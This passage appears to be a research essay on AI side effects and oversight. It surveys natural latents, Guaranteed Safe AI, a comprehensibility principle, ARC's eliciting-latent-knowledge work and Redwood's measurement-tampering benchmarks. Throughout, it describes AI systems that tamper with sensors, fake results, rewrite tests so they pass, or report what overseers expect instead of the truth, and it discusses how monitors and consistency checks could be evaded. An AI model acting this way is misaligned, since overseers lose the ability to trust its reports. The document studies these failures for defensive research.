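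A leak that reaches only one of the wells fails the redundancy condition, because the water in the other well holds no trace of it. An AI could explain everything the two wells have in common without having a variable for the leak. It might have one anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Natural latents work best for facts that leave evidence in many places, which the most worrying side effects do not. Wentworth and Lorell note that a natural latent does not always exist.

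The theorem also requires the AI and its overseers to make the same predictions. An AI that understands groundwater better than its overseers will make different predictions about the wells, so the theorem applies only to the parts of the world where their predictions still agree. In practice, concepts may match far more often than the theorem can guarantee. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and researchers have found what seem to be representations of many human concepts inside neural networks.

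### Guaranteed safe AI

People could also write down the variables they care about. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

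An explicit world model lets the specification cover effects that nobody perceives. Without one, a verifier can check only what the AI produces, not what happens as a result. Dalrymple and colleagues want to be able to define harm in terms of unobserved and even hypothetical variables, such as how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. They rank specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want. A panel of human judges relying on intuition is at level 1.

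The pointers problem remains, because someone still has to connect a word like "harm" to variables in the model. At level 4 of the ranking, for example, neural networks learn which physical states certain human concepts refer to, and a logical formula combines the results. If a network learns the wrong connection, the verifier will prove a claim about the wrong physical states.

Critics have concentrated on what the model leaves out. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that a proof applies to a model, not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the lander's onboard software fail. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even a perfect proof would not have reduced the other 80%. Zac Hatfield-Dodds,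 in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, argued that the approach only replaces the original problem with that of showing that the world model is accurate enough. He mentioned newly discovered RNA in the human gut whose function nobody really knows.

Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their definition requires the model to include every possible future effect relevant to the specification. They also acknowledge that a perfect model of physics would not be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic to people, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells.

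*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the proposal by distinguishing a correct model from an exact one. A model can place a machine's temperature below 50 degrees without specifying the exact temperature, and a proof that needs only this limit will still hold. Similarly, a model for a cleaning robot could list three places where a drain might lead and require the verifier to check all of them. If one is a river, the robot is not allowed to pour solvent down the drain.

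This deals well with things that people know they do not know, but it does not help with a variable that nobody thought to include. For example, if the model leaves out groundwater, the verifier may prove that pouring solvent on bare soil is harmless.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that the verifier has approved for n steps will be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 90% if ε is 0.0001 and 37% if ε is 0.001. But using the formula requires an upper limit on ε, and it is hard to estimate the chance of an omission that nobody suspects.

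The defence of the proposal adds a safeguard for this, a monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup system if they differ. This could catch many mistakes, but it depends on perception, even if the specification concerns the state. If the solvent seeps away without affecting any sensor, the observations will match the predictions and the monitor won't switch to the backup.

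The defenders also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that an explicit model at least lets other people inspect those assumptions. This seems to me the best argument for the proposal, since a hydrologist who read the model could point out that it omitted groundwater.

Defenders of the approach recommend it for electrical grids and supply chains, which scientists understand well, but not for chatbots. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could build a suitably cautious model of human psychology, which a specification would need in order to rule out manipulation.

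*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a world model and build a simpler, formally checkable version of it as they go. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) surveys 163 works and concludes that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe, because errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates.

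### What people could easily control or understand

A shorter list of candidate variables would make this easier. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?*, Q Home (2025) argues that people by default care only about variables they could, in principle, easily optimize or comprehend. Optimizing a variable here means pushing it in a chosen direction. Q Home, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, presents this as a philosophical principle about human values that holds whatever the true laws of physics are.

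The argument is that anything too hard for people to influence or understand in the past could not have become part of their values. New values grow out of old ones, so people care about complicated things because they resemble simpler things people already cared about. Q Home suggests, for example, that people care about real strawberries because these resemble the sight and taste of strawberries. On this account, people come to care about things they can't see by first caring about things they can.

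Because of the word "could", people do not have to know that a variable exists. Cave dwellers could easily control how many stone knives they had, and therefore how many "stone knives made of quantum waves", without having heard of quantum waves. Anyone could learn how a red-lipped batfish usually behaves, even if they never look at one.

Q Home wants to rank variables by a few simple mathematical properties. A green ball is easier to follow if it moves continuously, turns smoothly, is not too fast and does not have countless parts. A variable is easier to optimize if simple actions reliably change it. The ranking for a diamond comes out like this:

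| Variable | What makes it easy or hard | How likely people are to care |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond as a cloud of atoms, or an image of it | People can see or handle it | Most likely |
| Individual atoms in the diamond | Too small to handle | Less likely |
| Individual photons bouncing off it | Too fast to follow | Even less likely |
| Quantum entanglement with other objects | Works unlike anything in daily life | Least likely |

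The ranking removes many variables nobody cares about, but the diamond and its image tie for first. Q Home's comparison with hacking a video game shows the same thing. A player who wants infinite lives loses a life and keeps only the numbers in the computer's memory that went down, then gains a life and keeps only those that went up. After a few rounds, two numbers often remain, the actual number of lives and the number displayed on the screen. Filtering by simplicity leaves both the state and the observation, and the pointers problem is to tell them apart.

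An earlier post by Q Home, *Half-baked idea*, suggests how an AI watching a room full of animals through a camera could come to care about the animals, not their images. The AI looks for the model of the world with the most objects that move as the animals do in the video. Many such objects never appear on camera, so a model that contains only the pixels on a screen will have fewer of them. Q Home recognizes that the model's complexity needs a limit, since the AI could otherwise keep adding objects. A commenter doubts that the method would pick out the right objects even then, because the AI might assign the animals' properties to atoms or individual cells.

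### Paint, rainbows and subliminal influence

Q Home applies the ranking to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink, and proposes separating effects that simple variables can explain from effects that only more complicated variables can explain. The latter would be treated as undesirable by default.

| How the effect comes about | What the car's owner perceives | Q Home's verdict |
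|---|---|---|
| Paint makes the car pink | A pink car | Acceptable |
| The AI arranges water droplets in the air into a rainbow-like illusion | A pink car | Not acceptable |
| The owner notices the car, and this changes their state of mind | The car and their own reaction | Acceptable |
| The car changes the owner's state of mind subliminally | Nothing unusual | Not acceptable |

A perception-relative rule would wrongly permit both of the unacceptable cases, because the owner cannot distinguish the illusion from paint and does not notice the subliminal influence. Q Home's rule forbids both, whatever the owner sees, because droplets and subliminal effects are hard to understand and control. It also avoids the problem with counting atoms, since it allows an AI to try to spill as few drops of paint as possible but not to try to minimize its effect on individual atoms.

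The principle restricts the means an AI may use. It does not excuse results that nobody sees, though it can sound like an excuse for hidden harm because it is about what people can comprehend. Paint in a neighbour's pond is about as easy to understand as paint on a car, even if the AI tips it in at night and nobody ever looks.

However, the ranking does not determine which simple effects are acceptable, since a broken vase is also easy to understand. In the comments, Q Home describes the aim as drawing a box around human values and telling the AI not to disturb what is inside. The box would contain the vase, but also the colour of the cars, which the AI is supposed to change, so the AI would still need something like the list of permitted changes that Zhang and colleagues gave their robot.

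Q Home also hopes that the rule would stop an AI from deceiving its overseers. In another example, a robot is rewarded when cameras show it collecting stones into a pile. Picking up stones involves only simple variables, while hacking the cameras to produce fake video involves much more complicated ones, so a robot restricted to simple variables would actually collect the stones.

But deception can be simple too. The robot could hold a photograph of a pile of stones in front of the lens, which is no harder to understand than moving a stone. An AI assistant can redirect error messages with a short command. Q Home's second safeguard might help. Once the cameras show a fake pile, collecting real stones no longer affects the reward, and the robot could notice this and report it. This would work only if the robot reports such things even when keeping quiet would get it more reward.

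### Objections to the principle

A commenter called TsviBT thought the principle was wrong because people value things that they never fully understand. In TsviBT's view, friendship is worth having partly because a friend is another mind that can always surprise you, and fun also depends on novelty. Q Home replied that nobody can form preferences about something they cannot consider, so people who seem to care about something incomprehensible really care about its comprehensible properties. For example, a player may be unable to grasp the current value of a random number generator in a game, but wanting the generator to keep working as it does now is a comprehensible wish.

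TsviBT answered that this describes how people pursue their values in the short term, not the values themselves. An AI capable of killing everyone would have to think in new ways, and human values would need to carry over to ideas that no human has had. Q Home thought this definition of value was too demanding for the goal of keeping an AI from killing, brainwashing or disempowering people.

Q Home's answer seems good enough for most side effects, since an AI does not need a full account of friendship to know that it should not poison your friend. The answer is less convincing for gradual changes. An AI that talked to your friend every day might make them more agreeable and easier to predict through ordinary conversation alone, and every property of the friendship that you could easily describe might look the same or better.

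TsviBT also asked how anyone could tell which concepts an AI was using. Q Home assumes an AI that forms its concepts in a special language, designed so that people can measure how complex each concept is. TsviBT thought that making such an AI useful would amount to solving almost the whole alignment problem. Q Home mostly agreed that this was true of defining the language, but maintained that the principle shows what to base the language on. Q Home also did not know how to apply the idea directly to neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems.

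Another commenter, Davidmanheim, objected that people pursued delicious food for millennia without understanding food chemistry or how the brain works. Q Home answered that something counts as easy to comprehend if it behaves simply most of the time, even if nobody knows why, so people can want food to taste good without knowing which chemicals are responsible. Davidmanheim was not persuaded, arguing that people judge food with mental machinery they use but do not comprehend.

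Q Home accepts that some judgements depend on such machinery, including whether a film is good and whether a being is conscious, but does not think an AI has to settle them to avoid killing people or interfering with their brains. Consciousness is harder to set aside than the quality of films, because whether an AI may run simulations of people, which worried one of Armstrong's critics, depends largely on whether the simulated people can suffer.

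Charlie Steiner pointed out that what is easy depends on the available technology. An AI starting from nothing might learn to manipulate people before it could recreate the industry that makes pink paint. Once holograms became cheap and common, it might regard a hologram as an easy way to make a car look pink. He also doubted that people and AIs would share a single scale of complexity. Q Home replied that the scale should start from what is easy for people, and that the AI should keep any complicated processes needed to make paint away from them. But that includes keeping a paint factory's waste out of their water, and such pollution is the kind of side effect the rule was supposed to help with.

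### The principle and the groundwater leak

Pouring solvent on the ground is as easy to understand as mopping, so a rule that restricted only the cleaning robot's methods would allow it.

The leak counts because its result is also easy to understand. People have known for thousands of years that a well can go bad, and they could protect one by choosing where to dump their waste. "People can safely drink from this well" is therefore a variable they could easily understand and influence, even if nobody tests the water or knows that the robot was there. On this point the principle matches a definition based on lost abilities and differs from one based on perception.

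How the solvent moves through the soil and what it does inside human cells are much harder to follow, but Q Home does not require people to understand every step. The way flu spreads is simple, even though its exact effects on the body are complicated. When a doctor warns a patient that something incomprehensible could kill them, the patient still understands the important part, which is that they could die.

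A weaker poison is a harder test of the principle. If the solvent raises each person's lifetime risk of cancer by one in a million, no one could notice the change in their own risk or control it by any everyday action. Q Home could say that people care about it because it is connected to death, which they understand well. But many physical changes are remotely connected to somebody's death, and the principle does not specify how strong the connection has to be. As with Yudkowsky's poison, the expected deaths seem reason enough to count the leak, but that reason does not depend on how easy the risk is to comprehend.

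The principle also does not help the robot predict where the solvent will go. It ranks the variables in the robot's model, so it cannot rank a well that the model leaves out. If the model includes the well but the overseers' sensors do not reach it, the overseers need a way to get the robot to report what it knows. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

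## From 2021: getting a model to report what the sensors miss

An AI that plans by predicting the results of its actions may work out that solvent will reach a well even if no sensor will ever show it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such an AI to report what it has worked out. They regard the pointers problem as essentially the same difficulty. If the AI's reports were reliable, a penalty on side effects could depend on what the AI expects to happen, not only on what overseers will see.

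### The vault

The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but cannot operate the machinery, so an AI operates it. Part of the AI is a predictor, which uses the footage so far to predict what the camera would show after a possible sequence of actions. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

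Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might lock a robber out, while another might let the robber swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture. If the footage looks the same, people rate both sequences the same, and the search is no more likely to select the one that keeps the diamond.

But the predictor's calculations must differ between these plans. If it correctly predicts what a camera will show after a robber has tampered with it, its calculations must have accounted for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that the predictor "knows" about the tampering in this sense. They have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on clear cases. They want to add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject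 the plan without understanding how the theft would work.

### Two reporters with the same training score

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious on camera, and hope that the reporter still answers correctly when the tampering is subtle.

Let z be the predictor's internal state, o(z) the footage it predicts and a the sequence of actions. The reporter that people want, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, computes

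answer = T(z),

where T finds whatever in z represents the diamond and converts it into a human answer. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, T looks for the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. Training could instead produce a human simulator, which computes

answer = H(o(z), a),

where H is what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

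Whenever people judge correctly, T(z) and H(o(z), a) are equal, so both reporters get the same training score. When labels are wrong, the human simulator scores better, just as Demski's concept "labelled as a bridge" did. In practice, the two reporters give different answers only when the AI finds a plan that would fool people, which is when the owner most needs the truth.

The predictor already contains the correct information, so designers can try to favour the direct translator by looking at how each reporter reaches its answers. If they fail, any penalty based on the reporter's answers is relative to what overseers can perceive, because a human simulator would report a leak only if the footage would have led a person to suspect one.

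### Better labels, simpler reporters and consistent answers

Christiano and colleagues tested ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible world where it fails. One such world, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject the method, so a counterexample shows only that the method could fail.

In one proposal, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of 100 software weaknesses in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and exploits number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitated this observer would get the example wrong. But a reporter that simulated a more thorough observer could check for all 100 weaknesses and match the operator's labels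 every time. It would still miss an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor may learn from data faster than anyone can explain what it has learned.

Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to model how people reason about everything in the room, while a direct translator needs only a rule for finding diamonds. The penalty works if the predictor is fairly simple. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample set in Conway's Game of Life, where the predictor tracks individual cells and people think in terms of larger moving objects. The translator has to store the cell pattern for each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The researchers argue that the simulator's length grows more slowly, which means the penalty would eventually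 favour the simulator.

Overseers could also compare a reporter's answers across many cases. In the main example of this approach, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, which happens 1% of the time. Some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory. The predictor has learned that this corrupts the camera 49% of the time and makes the diamond appear safe, but people think it almost never matters. The reporters then give these answers for plans of this kind:

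| Reporter | Camera corrupted | Diamond really safe | Both | Both, if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 49% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Human simulator | About 25% | About 25% | Under 1% | About 6% |

The diamond appears safe in about half the cases. People regard corruption and a successful defence as equally likely explanations, so the human simulator divides those cases between them and almost never reports both. Overseers who expect the two events to be unrelated could find this lack of overlap suspicious and penalize it.

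A reporter could get around the check by starting with a human simulator's answers and adjusting them until the gap disappears. This requires information about where people's expectations are wrong, but a model only twice as large as the human one might provide it. If the predictor is a trillion times as large, cheating could take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight", and some check may still make honest reporting take less computation than cheating.

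The center then held a contest, receiving 197 proposals and awarding 32 prizes in 2022, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. Sam Marks won one for suggesting that a reporter's answers should change gradually when the world does. For example, a robber might raise a screen in front of the camera faster on each attempt, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator would switch from "stolen" to "safe" on the last attempt, although it is nearly identical to the one before. However, designers can measure only changes in the predictor's internal state, and the size of those changes may not match the size of changes in the world. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, for instance, adding "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning.

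### Extra and hypothetical sensors

Watching the vault from more angles helps a great deal against some kinds of tampering but not others. In an invented example, 100 of the plans an AI considers protect the diamond, and 10,000 only make it look safe on one camera. If the AI picks at random among these plans, the diamond is safe about 1% of the time. Three more cameras, each exposing 90% of the remaining fakes, leave only 10 fakes and raise the chance to about 91%. But if 500 of the original fakes work by altering the recordings from every camera, more cameras will not expose them, and the chance cannot rise above 100 in 600, or about 17%.

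Extra sensors might also help people give the reporter better labels. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses "held out" sensors, whose readings the predictor never has to predict but which people see before they label an example. The reporter could still learn to predict every sensor's reading and answer as a person would after seeing them all, which would make it a more thorough human simulator. The AI might find the held-out sensors or infer their locations from the overseers' past behavior. If it was unsure whether a sensor existed, it could predict a reading anyway.

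Another idea is to have a model predict the readings of sensors that nobody has installed. Overseers place real sensors at random and train the model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then ask the model what a camera behind the pedestal or a scale underneath it would have shown, and collect far more predicted readings than they could take with real sensors.

One problem is that the training data describes only real sensors. Given a description of a sensor that does not exist, the model may infer that something odd has happened to the data and predict what would follow from that. Even a correct prediction could be misleading. If the AI looks for sensors and tampers with any it finds, it would also have tampered with the hypothetical one, so the correct prediction is arguably the tampered reading.

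People could instead run new experiments afterwards, such as building an X-ray machine to see whether the vault is empty. This fails if the tampering also affects whatever records the result. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* asked for methods that would work even if no later action could reveal that anything was wrong. An experiment designed by an AI might also tamper with things itself and create the suspicious result it was meant to detect.

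Overseers might allow for this by treating a room as suspicious only if a short experiment can make something look wrong. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a fake that takes 10N + 100 steps to set up takes N steps to expose, so one that took 2,100 steps to set up would take 200 to expose. In an untouched room, an experiment could produce a false alarm by tampering for just over 100 steps. By this test, the room with the elaborate fake looks safer than the untouched one.

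For many side effects, overseers may need only an extra sensor. A robot that pours solvent on the ground because it is quick isn't trying to defeat a test of the well, so the test will catch it. An extra sensor is not enough when an AI searches for plans that will look good, because the search can find whatever the new sensor misses. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses making sensors so hard to fool that doing the task is easier. Overseers would not need perfect sensors, since they could reject any plan whose results might be fake. But sensor readings end up as data on a computer, and an AI that gained control of the computer could rewrite them. The center also thought it would be dangerous to rely on defences always staying ahead of highly capable AIs with a reason to defeat them.

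### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues require a reporter to answer only questions whose answers would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. If a robber has taken the diamond, "Is the diamond in the room?" has a clear answer, whatever technology the robber used. If someone has slowly replaced the diamond's atoms with other carbon atoms over many years, it is unclear whether the original diamond is still there, and a solution does not have to answer that question. "Is there solvent in this well?" would normally be a clear question.

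The main concern is why things look normal. A chair may look the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because nobody touched it, or because someone replaced it with a carefully chosen duplicate. The reporter does not have to explain how the swap worked, but it must not answer that nothing happened.

Christiano and colleagues hope to build an objective for a powerful AI from such simple answers by having people judge only the near future. The AI considers several possible versions of tomorrow, and a person asks the reporter whether they are fed, healthy and free in each. The person then chooses the future self, H₁, they would most trust to make the next decision. H₁ chooses H₂ in the same way, and so on for many steps. The AI predicts which present action the last person in the chain would prefer, and takes it. Nobody today has to say what a good distant future looks like. The AI may not need to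 predict people's later opinions in detail either, as long as it keeps them safe and their options open.

The plan assumes that people will make reasonable choices at each step and that the AI can keep them safe while acting for them. It is also vulnerable to harm that a person would not notice within a day. For example, a ten-second advertisement might lead someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. Christiano and colleagues accept that a reporter limited to clear questions would not flag this. They suggest comparing many versions of tomorrow that look equally good today. If only the version of the person who saw the advertisement ends up wanting paperclips, the AI should give that version's opinion little weight.

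This may work for manipulation, which requires a carefully chosen, unusual message, but pollution can be common. Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which breathing slightly unfamiliar air slowly damages people's judgement. Most possible mixtures of air would do this, so a comparison across many possible futures would treat damaged judgement as normal. They would avoid this by having the AI keep people in conditions similar to those they are adapted to. That looks like a sensible precaution, but it is close to an impact penalty for changing the environment, and someone still has to decide which conditions matter.

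### When the world becomes too strange to judge

In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, a reader distinguished between two problems. People may be unable to see a fact that they would understand if they saw it, or an AI may produce a world so strange that people could not judge it even if they saw everything. The reader worried that solving the first problem would not help with the second, harder one.

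Ajeya Cotra replied that the report does mostly set strange worlds aside. But it still covers thefts that use incomprehensible technology, because people can understand that the diamond is gone. Mark Xu wanted correct answers about diamonds "no matter how alien the world gets". He thought the world might change faster than people could understand it, and hoped clear answers would let AIs keep people's immediate surroundings understandable while they caught up. Another reply was that some parts of a world can be stranger than others, so people could still ask about an ordinary room even if the next one were bizarre.

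Charlie Steiner, who also commented on Q Home's principle, was not fully convinced, because what counts as "the same diamond" depends on how people think about diamonds. An AI that searches hard enough may find cases where that way of thinking breaks down. Ramana Kumar doubted that a question could be unambiguous if no set of observations could settle it. The reply was that, in a toy universe whose rules are fully known, an outsider could say whether the diamond was in the room even if nobody inside could ever find out.

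If that answer is right, even a generous perception-relative definition misses losses that are real and easy to understand but that no test can detect. The replies to the critic seem sufficient for diamonds and wells. They do not help with something like a new kind of ecosystem, because overseers may not yet have an opinion about it for the AI to predict. The plan leaves such cases to later, wiser people, but an irreversible change might remove the choice before they can make it.

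### Good results for unusual reasons

By late 2022 the Alignment Research Center was concentrating on a method that does not require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the method. Researchers start with cases where the diamond looks safe because it is safe, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce the steady image. The explanation might be, roughly, that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to good footage, they check whether the same explanation applies.

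If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same because the robber chose a good fake. The usual explanation fails, so the method flags the plan. In mathematical terms, let f(x) measure how safe the diamond looks in case x, and let E[f] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new case x*, the method asks how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation among the trusted cases.

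Ordinary anomaly detection flags unusual inputs. A snowstorm at the vault would be an unusual input, but the diamond might still look safe on camera for the normal reason. A robbery on an ordinary afternoon could begin with a familiar input, yet the diamond could look safe on camera for an unusual reason.

The center suggested testing the method on backdoors. A researcher trains a model to behave normally except when the input contains a secret trigger, and the detector has to identify which outputs the trigger caused. At the time, the center had no adequate definition of an explanation and thought it might be impossible to find one for a large model.

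There might also be no efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this with an old test for prime numbers. To test n, one picks a smaller number a and checks whether aⁿ leaves a remainder of a when divided by n. Every prime passes and most other numbers fail, but 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every choice of a. Someone who knew only this test and asked an AI for a prime with some rare property might get a number like 561. Better tests now exist, but mathematicians went many years without them. Similarly, a predictor might forecast good footage both when the diamond is safe and when it is not, without containing anything that a practical check could use to distinguish the two cases.

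The center knew of no actual case in which two clearly different mechanisms defeated every known efficient check, but guessed there was only about a 20% chance of a general result strong enough to rule out this problem for sensor tampering.

The method has a more basic limitation for side effects, because it examines why the observations look good. It might catch a robot that put clean water in the sample bottle to hide a polluted well, but it would probably miss one that mopped the floor and poured the solvent where no sensor could detect it, since the floor would look clean for the normal reason. If the robot had poured solvent there in the trusted cases too, even a detector that examined the leak would treat it as normal. An honest reporter could reveal the leak, provided someone asked where the solvent went.

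### What researchers can read from models in 2026

Researchers can now recover some of the information that language models represent but do not output. They often use probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes earlier experiments with "quirky" models, which researchers had trained to give wrong answers in some situations. Simple linear probes could recover the right answers even when these models' outputs were wrong. Other researchers have trained decoders to describe a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second personality within the model, which can draw on the model's internal states to report the information they contain.

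These results make the direct translator seem more achievable than it did in 2021, at least for facts that people can check. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained with limited supervision generalized reasonably well. According to the paper, the main challenge is finding patterns that still match the truth on questions people cannot verify, which is where the human simulator and direct translator would give different answers.

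*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) demonstrates a close parallel to the two reporters. A probe fitted only to cases where a model complies with its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the model was supposed to give. A linear probe could still read the truth from the model's internal activity, but those examples don't determine which signal the probe should detect. Similarly, an overseer who fitted a probe to a cleaning robot's approved jobs might get one that detects "the overseer would approve" instead of "the well is clean".

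Overseers could reduce this risk by training many different reporters and treating a plan as a problem if any of them reports tampering, as Christiano and colleagues recommended. If each of five reporters independently has a 30% chance of being a direct translator, there is an 83% chance that at least one is. But reporters trained on the same labels are likely to make the same mistakes, so the real figure would be lower. The method also stops working if training rewards any reporter for raising alarms or for disagreeing with the others.

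The tests usually depend on answers that researchers already have. *MechELK* (2026) uses 1,200 factual questions with quirky models and compares the answers it extracts with the correct ones. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses a more realistic setting, Chinese models that censor some topics. It tries ten instructions and every layer of each model to find the best probe, which requires questions with known answers. Overseers have no such answers for a leak that nobody has found, so researchers have to simulate that situation by withholding the truth from the method they are testing, as experiments on measurement tampering have done since 2023.

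## From 2023: experiments on telling tampered measurements from real success

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, presents datasets for testing ways to detect measurement tampering. This is when an AI makes several measurements show success although the intended outcome did not occur, as when a coding AI rewrites its tests so that they pass. The researchers asked whether a model that predicts measurements can learn to tell real successes from faked ones without any labelled examples of fakes.

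### Four datasets

Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a yes-or-no label for whether the outcome really occurred, which the detector never sees in training. In the trusted set, every measurement agrees with the label. This set represents an early stage of training, when an AI imitates people and its overseers still understand what it does. In the untrusted set, which represents a later stage, the measurements can be wrong. An untrusted example with all its measurements positive is a "real positive" if the outcome occurred and a "fake positive" if it did not.

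One dataset turns the story of the diamond in the vault into short computer programs. The vault is a list that initially contains a diamond. A "protector" and then a "robber" run commands, and the program takes three measurements: whether anything in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether anything is as hard as one, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond".

| What happens | Shine | Hardness | Printed name | Diamond still there? |
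|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does anything | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robber removes the last item | No | No | No | No |
| The protector adds shiny glass at the end, then the robber removes the last item | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The protector puts a hard rock at the front and rewrites the shine and printing commands, then the robber removes the last item | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The robber uses the same command to take the glass in the third program and the diamond in the fourth. In the fourth, the rock passes the hardness test and the rewritten commands pass the other two. If the protector had added only the rock, the hardness test would have been positive and the other two negative. Such disagreements between tests became the most useful clue in the experiments.

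Roger and colleagues generated the programs from 105 hand-written templates, 29 of which never lead to tampering. The training data had 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% were real positives, 10% were fake positives, 15% had mixed measurements and the rest were negative on all three.

For the second dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and analyses the transactions, and in some stories the AI forges the evidence. GPT-4 also decided what the auditor would find and whether the money was really there. To make the task harder, the researchers included stories in which the AI earns real money by hacking or identity theft, which sounds like tampering but does not falsify the audit.

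In the third dataset, a model rewrites a passage according to a list of rules, and the detector has to tell whether the last rule applied. That rule adds joy, predictions and a reference to a film, but other rules can add similar things. The fourth dataset is about whether a function is correct, and the measurements are test results. For example, a function that should add x and y but returns 2x will pass if the tests only check 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

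### How the detectors work

The researchers first trained a language model, with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters, to predict the measurements from the text. They hoped that predicting the measurements would require the model to work out whether the diamond was there. Most of their techniques then train a probe on the model's internal representation of the example and differ in what the probe learns to recognize.

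| Technique | Examples the probe learns from | What it learns to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted-data probe | Trusted | All measurements are positive |
| Probing for evidence of tampering | Trusted, plus untrusted with mixed measurements | The measurements agree with each other |
| Dirtiness probing | Trusted and untrusted with all measurements positive | The example is trusted |
| Probing after concept erasure | Trusted, with some information removed | All measurements are positive |

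The trusted-data probe has the same problem as the two reporters in the vault example, because "all measurements are positive" fits the trusted labels just as well as "the diamond is there" does.

Probing for evidence of tampering avoids this problem by using failed attempts. If an AI hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings will conflict. A probe can learn what such failures look like inside the model and may then recognize successful tampering too. Dirtiness probing relies on fakes looking stranger to the model than real successes. This seems less dependable, since a real success in an unfamiliar situation can also look strange.

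Concept erasure removes the information that the probe should not use. Let e be the internal representation and d a direction of length 1 that points from the average untrusted example with a negative measurement to the average one with none. The method replaces e with

e′ = e − (e · d)d.

A linear probe on e′ can then no longer predict whether all of an untrusted example's measurements are positive. If it can still predict the trusted labels, it may be using information about the diamond.

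The researchers also tried exclusion fine-tuning, which changes the whole model. They trained it to predict each measurement on all the data, but excluded the untrusted positives when training it to predict whether all the measurements were positive. The model might then stop using signs of tampering for the overall prediction while still using the diamond. This probably does not explain the results, because the method worked about as well without the training on individual measurements, scoring 0.90 on the diamonds instead of 0.89.

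That score is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one:

P(score of real positive > score of fake positive).

Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The two simple baselines were models trained to predict whether all measurements were positive, one using only the trusted data and the other using all the data. Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true answers to get an upper bound.

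### The results in 2023

| Dataset | Best technique | Compared with the simple baselines | Compared with a probe trained on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds | Evidence of tampering | Much better | Somewhat worse |
| Stories | Evidence of tampering | Better | Much worse |
| Rewritten texts | Evidence of tampering | Better | Much worse |
| Functions | A simple baseline | No technique did better | Much worse |

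On the diamonds, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 and dirtiness probing 0.91. If the scores of real and fake successes follow two bell curves of equal width, a 0.93 detector with a cut-off that lets through 5% of the fakes also rejects about a third of the real successes. Starting with 2,000 fakes and 8,000 real successes, as in the diamond training data, about 100 fakes and 5,400 real successes would remain, and the share of fakes would fall from 20% to under 2%. That could be useful in training, where overseers can do without some good examples, but it would be a poor safeguard against an AI that needs to get past it only once.

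On the stories, some detectors trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank fakes above real successes.

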